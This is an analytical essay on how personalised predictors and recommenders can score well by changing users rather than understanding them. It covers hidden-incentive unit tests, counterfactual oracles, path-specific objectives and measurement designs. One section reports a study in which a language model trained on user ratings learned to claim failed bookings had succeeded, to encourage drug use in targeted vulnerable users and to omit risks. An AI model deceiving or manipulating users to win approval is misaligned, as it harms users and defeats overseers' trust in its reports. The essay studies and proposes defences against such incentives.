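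The problem gets worse with more candidates. Suppose a team builds ten versions whose withheld accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and whose display effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. The version with the best online score will beat the average version by about 6.9 points. This gain splits in proportion to the two variances, 4 and 16, so only 1.4 points come from better prediction of unassisted behaviour and 5.5 come from a larger display effect. If the team had chosen on withheld accuracy, prediction of unassisted behaviour would have improved by 3.1 points.

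### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim about social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argues that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*). Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told senators that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest recommender systems do this, and that one would expect more polarisation as a result.

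The argument requires that what a system displays can change what people like. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the plasticity of preferences and warns that a machine might gradually mould preferences to be easier to satisfy. The argument also requires that some preferences make people more predictable than others, and that predictable people bring in more clicks. Russell thinks people with extreme views are more predictable, but he cites only common sense for this. Finally, training must credit today's recommendations for clicks that come weeks later, and must be able to detect that effect among all the other reasons people click.

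Google's advertising experiments support the idea that displays can change behaviour for months, but there is little direct evidence for the whole argument. Russell told the senators that large-scale experiments were impossible because the companies were secretive. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

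The forum post argues that current algorithms probably gain little this way, because any gain from changing people's tastes would be small compared with noise and the gains from matching their present tastes. It also notes that someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may predictably watch more of it without any change in their underlying preferences. This is a fair objection to Russell's claim about preferences, but more predictable viewing raises an accuracy score whether or not preferences have changed.

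### Why short-horizon training seems safe

Another objection is that many systems don't optimise for the long run at all. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, meaning they aim to satisfy users' current desires, although companies increasingly optimise for long-term engagement. A commenter on the forum post cites a Facebook experiment that adjusted notifications using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, and adds that it is unclear how much long-term planning the experiment needed.

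The running app shows why ordinary training gives no reward for influence. If $p$ is the forecast it displays for dry days and $R(p)$ is the share of those days on which she runs, the average squared error is

$$\mathrm{PR}(p) = R(p)\,(1-p)^2 + \big(1-R(p)\big)\,p^2$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PR}}{dp} = \underbrace{2\,\big(p - R(p)\big)}_{\text{fit to current behaviour}} + \underbrace{R'(p)\,(1-2p)}_{\text{change in behaviour}}$$

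Retraining on the log treats her recorded runs as fixed, so it accounts only for the first term. That term is zero at the stable forecast of 76.7%, but the second term is −0.13, so a higher forecast would lower the online error. The two terms cancel at 90%, the optimal forecast from the earlier table.

But if the developer tries several forecasts on users and keeps the one with the lowest online error, they will choose the 90% forecast, even though no training step rewarded influence. The objection therefore holds for supervised training on recorded behaviour, but it doesn't cover how developers choose among trained models afterwards.

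### A unit test for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this gap between training and selection. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes. An incentive for such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the score. A present incentive is *revealed* if the training procedure would lead a learner to exploit it, and *hidden* otherwise. They built two very simple tasks, called unit tests, to check whether a training procedure reveals the incentive.

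In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds slightly more than 0.25 to its squared error now and makes the next round easier. A learner fails the test if it makes the worse prediction to get the easier round.

The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

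| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more now than cooperating but reduces the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the immediate reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting. Cooperating is like showing a person a slightly wrong forecast today because it will make their behaviour more regular tomorrow.

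With ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. They often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. The objective was the same, and selection used only performance on the last step before each replacement. But a learner that is cooperating now has probably cooperated before, so it is scored under the better conditions its earlier cooperation produced.

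Two further experiments helped to explain the failures. A different outer procedure also revealed the incentive when it adjusted learners to increase their total reward over several steps, but not when it considered only one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in 10 of 30 runs with no selection at all. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so its estimate of the value of cooperating could include the benefits of having cooperated earlier. This result is fragile, however, because Q-learning failed only with a specially chosen starting state and an artificial first memory.

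Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time.

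They then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender puts one article at the top for one user. By design, the user becomes more interested in that article's topic, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. The researchers ran 40 trials, each with 20 recommenders running at once. In half of the trials, they selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps, and in the other half they used no selection.

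Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was usually all one type of user. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests weak predictors can't exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't solve the problem here. Krueger and colleagues believe this is because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

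The simulation can't show how much real users would change, because its designers assumed that recommendations change people. It does show that selection can amplify the change. A company that releases several versions of an assistant, waits a few months and keeps the most accurate one is running a slow version of the same selection process. Swapping models between users would be awkward for a personal model, because its value comes from staying with one person. A company could instead rotate the shared parts, such as the base model or the method of updating, but each new version would then serve users with habits that the previous version had encouraged.

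### Language models trained on users' reactions

Krueger and colleagues used small networks. Later work on language models tests a related risk, that training on users' reactions rewards a model for influencing those reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

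Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, because users gave poor ratings when it reported the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded this. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them from the information it had about them and behaved normally with everyone else. Safety training and filtering by other language models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

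In two of the four settings, each conversation was a single exchange, so the model couldn't benefit from changing a user for later. This qualifies the argument about short horizons, because a short horizon removes the reward for influencing later occasions but not the reward for influencing a reaction that is itself the score. A displayed prediction can change what a person does before the assistant is scored on it. Reinforcement learning that rewards each match can therefore favour persuasive predictions even if it counts only the current occasion's reward.

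Language models also played the users, the researchers chose what those users would reward, and the score measured approval rather than predictive accuracy. In the setting closest to steering, users asked for advice about a risky choice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, more users went ahead, and their good experiences raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

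Some companies have trained chatbots on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts which replies users of the Meta AI chatbot will mark with a "Love" reaction. The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counter this.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, concludes that models that predict user reactions are too easy to exploit for a chatbot to be trained directly on their predictions. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skipped it after a clarifying question. The team therefore used predicted reactions only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies. These reports show that real approval is a biased target, but they don't measure whether the chatbots changed their users.

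### Scoring only predictions that nobody saw

If displaying a prediction can raise its score, one solution is to score only predictions that are not displayed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They worried that a very capable oracle could manipulate people through its answers, so they designed a *counterfactual oracle* that could not raise its score by doing so.

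The oracle gives an answer $o$ about some future quantity $F$, such as a share price. With a small probability, an *erasure* occurs, in which nobody sees the answer and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Its reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, and $S$ is a scoring rule, such as negative squared error, that gives the best average score for stating the expected value of $F$. On the only occasions that count, nobody has read the answer, so it can't affect the outcome:

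$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

The oracle therefore does best by stating what it expects to happen if nobody sees its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network's published prediction was 6. When trained only on cases where its predictions were erased before anyone saw them, the network learned to predict profits almost perfectly in those cases, but it remained wrong when its predictions were published. Repeatedly retraining it on profits that followed published predictions would have led it to predict 10.5 for this company, which is what the company would make if that prediction were published.

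A personal model could learn in the same way from cases in which its predictions are randomly withheld. The running app would then settle on 70%, the runner's unassisted rate, and a developer choosing between models A and B would pick A. However, the forecast would look slightly too low to her once the app displayed it.

Training data would also become scarce. If an assistant makes 20 predictions a day and withholds a tenth of them, it gets only two training examples a day. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the outcome must be measurable when nobody reads the answer, which rules out a score like Coco's.

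*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the *planning world*, an imagined world the system uses to work out its answer. A personal assistant built this way wouldn't actually have to hide predictions from the person. But it would need an accurate model of what the person does when they see no prediction, and it usually can't learn one from the logs of an assistant that shows every prediction.

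### How carry-over brings the reward back

Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their safety claim to episodic tasks, in which a system's reward depends only on the current question. They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

A personal assistant runs into a similar problem every day, because earlier displays can shape what people do when it withholds a prediction. Suppose that models A and B stay frozen for six months, there is no drift, and each has its own group of users:

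| Accuracy when withheld | Users, month one | Users, month six | People who never saw predictions, month six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 62% | 50% |

By month six, B's users have acquired habits that B predicts well, so B scores higher even on withheld predictions. The comparison doesn't reward B for influencing the occasions it covers, but choosing B on that basis rewards it for having influenced earlier ones. Supervised training on the withheld data would be safer than selecting a model this way, because it would fit the new habits without rewarding the earlier displays for creating them.

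The developer can avoid rewarding carry-over by comparing both models' silent predictions on a group that is never shown predictions, like the one in the eight-week trial, though this doesn't measure how useful either assistant would be.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general approach based on a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. A displayed suggestion might raise later accuracy by prompting useful feedback or by changing the person's habits. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that follow approved paths in the graph.

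The developer first decides which parts of the world are *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for them and easy to harm them by deliberate influence. A person's preferences are the main example. Let $a$ be the system's action, $\bar a$ a default action such as displaying nothing, and $Z$ the delicate state. Ordinary training maximises the average of $U(a, Z_a)$, the reward when the action has all its usual effects. The path-specific version maximises the average of

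$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

which is the reward the action would earn if the delicate state had developed as it does under the default. In the example above, this would score model B's predictions against the habits people would have had without it, so B would get 50% in month six.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a simulated agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which is worth 10 points when clear, while the long route is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to clear the way. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long route, but uses the short one if the person is in the river for some other reason. A personal model trained this way could adapt to changes in someone's habits without being rewarded for causing them.

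Farquhar and colleagues also reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first, but only by slowing learning, and eventually increased it. Some drift remained with every method, even when recommendations were random, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. A system with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it.

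The method also needs a correct causal graph, and nobody has one for a person's habits, preferences and daily work. Even with a graph, experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one step without further assumptions. In the news simulation, the researchers could compute how interests would have developed because they had written the rules. For a real person, a developer would have to estimate this, perhaps from a group of people who were never shown the predictions. If the graph omits one of the ways that showing predictions changes habits, the objective will still reward influencing the person in that way.

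## Whether understanding a person can be separated from changing them

The designs in the earlier sections rest on an argument with three premises:

1. There is a fact about what the person would have done if the assistant had shown no prediction.
2. Understanding the person means predicting that unassisted behaviour.
3. If displaying a prediction produced the agreement, the agreement is no evidence of understanding.

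If all three premises hold, accuracy on withheld predictions measures understanding and the display effect doesn't. Each is open to a serious objection, and the last two need rewording.

### Whether there is a fact about unassisted behaviour

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling an existing one. In experiments they began publishing in 1971, people compared two bets of similar average value, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The bet they preferred depended on whether they were choosing or setting a price, and neither answer is more clearly their real preference.

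If a preference can depend on the question a person is asked, it can also depend on what the screen shows them. The autocomplete users described earlier often read the suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, so probably not all of them had a sentence in mind that the suggestion replaced.

But people don't construct all their preferences on the spot. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied MovieLens members who had guessed how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. In 238 cases, the member had rated the film at least 30 days earlier, typically about four years earlier, and had apparently forgotten. These guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The guesses couldn't have influenced ratings that already existed, so some part of the members' taste must have lasted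 in between.

Chen and colleagues also looked at 1,444 cases in which a member rated the same film twice, usually years apart. The two ratings correlated at 0.86 but were identical in only 49% of cases. People may settle on the exact number of stars when they are asked, but they seem to base it on fairly stable tastes. But MovieLens shows predicted ratings throughout the site, so similar predictions may have pulled both ratings the same way and made tastes look more stable than they are.

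Some behaviour does vary without any hidden preference behind it. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ideas for proactive home assistants but reports no experiments, points out that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions. In that case, there is no single action the person would have taken, only a probability of each. The premise can be weakened to allow for this, because the earlier designs compare averages and don't need a definite answer for any one occasion. The runner has an unassisted rate of 70% even if there is no fact about whether she would have run on a particular Tuesday.

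This kind of variability also limits how accurate a model can become by learning about a person. If someone picks between two cafés as if by tossing a coin, no model can predict her unassisted choice more than half the time on average. If an assistant's accuracy on her choices rises to 80%, she has probably become more regular. But the developer should first check that her choices didn't depend on something the model had no data on, such as which colleague was free for lunch. In that case, giving the model access to her calendar could raise its accuracy without changing her.

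Another objection is that nobody's behaviour is free of influence. When an assistant withholds a suggestion about lunch, the person still sees adverts, hears what colleagues are ordering and uses an app that lists its bestsellers first. Suppose she orders the salad on 60% of days when the assistant suggests it. When the assistant is silent, she orders it on 45% of days if the app lists its bestsellers first and on 30% if it lists dishes alphabetically. The suggestion adds 15 points to the first baseline, while the suggestion and the bestseller list together add 30 points to the second. Neither baseline shows what she would order if nothing influenced her.

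However, an experiment needs a stated comparison, not an uninfluenced self. The comparison could be the same app, on the same kind of day, with the assistant's suggestion hidden. Given that comparison, the 15 points are as well defined as a drug's effect on people who also eat, sleep and take other medicines.

Anyone who makes this reply must concede two points. First, the division of an accuracy gain into learning and steering is relative to a baseline, so a developer who reports the division should also report the baseline. Second, behaviour without the assistant isn't necessarily more authentic. Someone who uses an assistant to keep to a training plan might regard her unassisted behaviour as a series of lapses. The designs can measure how far the assistant changed her behaviour, but they can't determine which version of it she would rather be judged by.

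### The person who always takes the first option

We ordinarily count knowing how a person responds to advice as part of knowing them, and defining understanding as the ability to predict unassisted behaviour leaves this out. A friend who knows that you always order whatever the waiter recommends understands something about you, even if she can't guess what you would cook at home.

In an extreme case, a lunch app lists five dishes and one customer always orders whichever is at the top. When she orders by phone, with no list in front of her, she asks for soup 60% of the time and each of the other four dishes 10% of the time. The following table shows how often each of three models of her correctly predicts her order.

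| What she sees | Model that knows only that she takes the first dish | Model that knows only her phone orders | Model that knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup listed first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Curry listed first | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| No list | 20% | 60% | 60% |

If the app puts each model's top prediction first, all three are right every time, including the one that picks a dish at random, so an ordinary online evaluation can't tell them apart. Withholding the list identifies the model that captures only the person's tendency to order the first dish. The other two still score the same, even though one of them would be wrong every time the restaurant put curry at the top.

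A stronger test asks the model to predict what the person would do under several different displays, including wrong ones:

1. Before anything appears, the model logs a separate forecast for each possible display: nothing, a likely option, an unlikely option and a prediction made for somebody else.
2. A random draw decides which display the person sees.
3. The developer scores only the forecast for that display.

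The earlier design that randomised what a prediction said only measured the person's response. Here, the model has to forecast it.

Let $q(x,d)$ be the model's forecast of the probability that the person will take some action in situation $x$ if display $d$ appears. Let $Y(d)$ be 1 if they would then take it and 0 if not, and let $\pi(d)$ be the fixed probability of drawing that display. The model's average squared error is

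$$\text{error}(q) = \sum_d \pi(d)\; \mathbb{E}\big[(q(x,d) - Y(d))^2\big]$$

The person sees $d$ but never $q(x,d)$, so the forecast can't alter the outcome used to score it. Squared error therefore rewards honest forecasts again. The displays must come from a source the tested model doesn't control, such as a frozen model or a fixed list. If the tested model could choose them, it might score well by picking suggestions that almost everyone follows.

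The model has to learn what Kim and Perdomo call Nature, the true probability of an outcome given the person's situation and the prediction displayed. They prove that a developer can use data from randomly assigned displays to learn a single predictor that, for many objectives, supports decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond to predictions, but it applies to yes-or-no outcomes and a limited set of displays, and the data required grow with the number of displays.

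One of those objectives could be to forecast accurately, and another to make the person say yes whether or not the forecast is accurate. The same predictor would serve both, so a model that passes the stronger test can also be used to find the most effective way to steer the person. Passing is good evidence that the model understands the person, but no evidence that the assistant won't change them.

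A model could also pass by memorising what the person did under each familiar display. The developer can check for this by adding a few displays that were not in the model's training data. To predict how the person responds to these, the model needs some general knowledge of her, such as that she follows suggestions about food but not about work.

In the earlier calculation, detecting a 12-point difference took about 253 occasions in each condition, so testing five displays would take about 1,265 occasions, or 63 days at 20 predictions a day. On many of those occasions, the person would see a suggestion that the developer expected to be useless. That may be acceptable for lunch or music if the person has agreed to it, but not for medical advice.

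Understanding a person includes predicting both what they do unassisted and how they respond to suggestions. A developer who measures accuracy only when predictions are hidden from the person should claim only to predict unassisted behaviour. Someone who always takes the first option on a lunch list may have no strong preferences about lunch, in which case a model that captures only this habit misses little while the person is choosing from the list.

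### Suggestions people are glad to have followed

Suppose an assistant suggests a film that someone has never heard of, and she watches it and loves it. Without the suggestion, she wouldn't have watched it, and the assistant's prediction that she would watch it would have counted as a miss. The suggestion therefore caused all of the agreement between the prediction and what she did. Still, the model's success seems to be some evidence that it understood her taste.

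*The Economics of Recommender Systems*, the MovieLens field experiment mentioned earlier, separated the effects of information and attention. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to a set the site could ask about in a survey, and one to a set it could both ask about and recommend. The survey showed only a film's title and poster and asked users how they expected to rate it and how sure they were, so it drew attention to the film without revealing the site's prediction.

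The main analysis covers 1,006 people over about six months in 2021. The researchers first measured watching by counting any rating entered during the study. They also used a stricter measure that required evidence that the person had watched the film recently, such as an earlier answer that they hadn't seen it.

| Set of films | Watched, stricter measure | Watched, any rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
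| Site could ask about them | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Site could ask about and recommend them | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the stricter measure, drawing attention to a film added only 0.2 points, while recommending it added another 1.8. On the looser measure, drawing attention added 1.1 points, probably because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen long ago. These figures come from groups of three in which the site had asked about or recommended at least one film. Some films in the last row were never recommended, so the table probably understates the effect of a recommendation.

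Recommendations also raised the chance that someone opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, but asking about the film did not. This suggests that recommendations led people to find out more for themselves, which is different from going along with the site. A revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), concludes that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced consumers.

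The evidence that recommendations changed people's expectations is weaker. On average, a recommendation didn't bring someone's expected rating detectably closer to the site's prediction. It did so only when the person had been unsure, and the estimates imply a shift of about a twentieth of a star for the least certain answers. The researchers could measure this only for films that people still hadn't watched, which leaves out anyone the recommendation had already persuaded to watch. Recommended films also appeared at the top of the home page and could be clicked on, while the survey offered no link, so part of the 1.8 points may come from prominence and convenience.

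A recommender can evidently be much better at getting people to watch a film than at predicting how much they will like it, so more viewing doesn't show that people were glad they watched. Chen and colleagues' later data from the same site include 445 films that MovieLens had ranked among a member's top hundred. Its predictions for these films correlated at only 0.21 with the ratings members later gave, compared with 0.64 for members' own guesses. The site's predictions were bunched closely together, which makes a high correlation harder, but another recommender that the researchers trained reached 0.52 on the same films. Across all the films in the main comparison, those that MovieLens predicted would get five stars averaged 3.8.

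A suggestion therefore combines two predictions, that the person will choose a film and that they will like it if they do, and a developer should score them separately. Displaying the suggestion can cause the choice. Correctly predicting that the person will like the film can be evidence of understanding even if they would never have found it alone, as long as the display didn't also make them like it. The television experiments showed that a displayed rating can pull the viewer's own rating toward it.

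A developer could deal with this by presenting every suggestion in the same way, with no predicted rating, and randomising whether each one was chosen for that person or for someone else. If people consistently prefer the films chosen for them, the model must have captured something about their taste. The developer could also pay people to watch whichever film they were assigned, so that differences in who decides to watch don't distort the result.

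There is some evidence that suggestions can help people get what they already want by changing what they choose. In a large pre-registered online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) compared markets where everyone agrees which product is best with markets where tastes differ. Ordinary ratings helped consumers only when everyone agreed, but algorithmic recommendations restored the benefit when tastes differed.

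The premise holds in a narrower form. If someone did what the assistant predicted because it showed them the prediction, their action is not evidence that the assistant understood them, but their later experience may be evidence that it did.

### Measures that accuracy leaves out

**Endorsement after a delay.** A developer can ask people, some weeks after they followed a suggestion, whether they are glad they did. The question should be about the choice, because advice can change people's decisions without changing their opinion of the adviser, as it did in the investment experiment. Waiting also helps to rule out the possibility that people are just repeating an earlier answer. Chen and colleagues found that members' guesses correlated at 0.69 with ratings given at least 30 days later, the same as in the whole sample, so members were probably not just repeating remembered numbers.

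But a delay also gives people more time to conform to the suggestions. If months of suggestions have changed what someone likes, they will judge the suggestions by their new tastes and may approve of all of them. People may also defend a choice because they made it. It helps to record what people expect and want before they see any suggestions, and to ask the same questions of a group that never sees any. Even then, a developer has to decide whether the earlier or later preferences should count, which no experiment can settle.

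The people who answer may also be unrepresentative, as Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) warn in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. Members left 98.8% of the dataset's three million prompts unanswered. They later rated 10.2% of the unseen films for which they had guessed five stars, but only 0.6% of those for which they had guessed one star. If people mostly report on things they expected to like, endorsement will look high regardless of how good the suggestions were.

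If someone returns to their old restaurants as soon as an assistant stops suggesting new ones, they may never have liked the new ones much, or they may have liked them but found booking a table too much trouble. If they keep going to the new ones, they may have found places they like or just formed a habit. Reversals reveal conformity that depends on continued suggestions, but the most deeply ingrained conformity produces no reversal. A developer who treats persistence as approval would therefore rate highest the assistant that changed people most permanently. Developers would learn more by removing the suggestions, making the old and new options equally easy, and then asking people why they chose as they did.

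A developer who tracks the variety of a person's behaviour alongside a model's accuracy would notice if that behaviour became more regular. Suppose someone eats at four places equally often. Always predicting the same place is right 25% of the time. If she starts going to that place 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, the same prediction is right 70% of the time. Entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, falls from 2 bits to about 1.36.

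A deadline or a new job can also reduce variety, and lower variety isn't always bad, since she may have found a place she loves. Conformity can also increase variety. If an assistant suggests a different restaurant every day and she always goes, her lunches will be very varied but entirely determined by the assistant. An and colleagues propose that an assistant should recognise when a person has no single stable preference, and perhaps rotate among acceptable options instead of trying to find a favourite. That would avoid pushing people toward regularity, but their choices would still depend on the assistant.

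**Agreement with the person's own repeated answers.** People don't always give the same answer twice, so it seems unfair to expect a model to match every one. In 2024, Park and colleagues built simulated versions of about a thousand people from interviews and scored them against each participant's own consistency. On a standard social survey, the simulations reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. The measure is

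$$\text{scaled accuracy} = \frac{\text{model's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with themselves}}$$

Scaled accuracy can exceed 1. The runner goes out on 70% of dry days without a forecast. A model that always predicts a run is right 70% of the time, while her behaviour on two randomly chosen dry days matches only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so the model's scaled accuracy is 1.21. Chen and colleagues similarly call the agreement between repeated ratings "a reference, not a ceiling". If each rating is a stable taste plus independent noise of equal size, and two ratings correlate at 0.86, a perfect forecast of the taste would correlate with either one at $\sqrt{0.86}$, or about 0.93.

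Conformity can change both the numerator and the denominator of scaled accuracy. If the app displays its 90% forecast, the runner goes out on 80% of dry days. The model that always predicts a run is then right 80% of the time. But her agreement with herself also rises, to 68%, so scaled accuracy falls slightly to 1.18. Here, scaling removes the apparent gain because it adjusts for her greater regularity.

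Scaled accuracy can also exaggerate a gain. Suppose a model matches 50% of someone's answers and she repeats 70% of them, for a scaled accuracy of 0.71 (50/70). If she sees the model's predictions only the first time, the model might match 65% of her first answers, while she repeats only 60% of them without the predictions to influence her. Scaled accuracy rises to 1.08 (65/60), though the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, a developer should collect both sets of answers from people who see no predictions on either occasion, ideally from a group that has never seen any.
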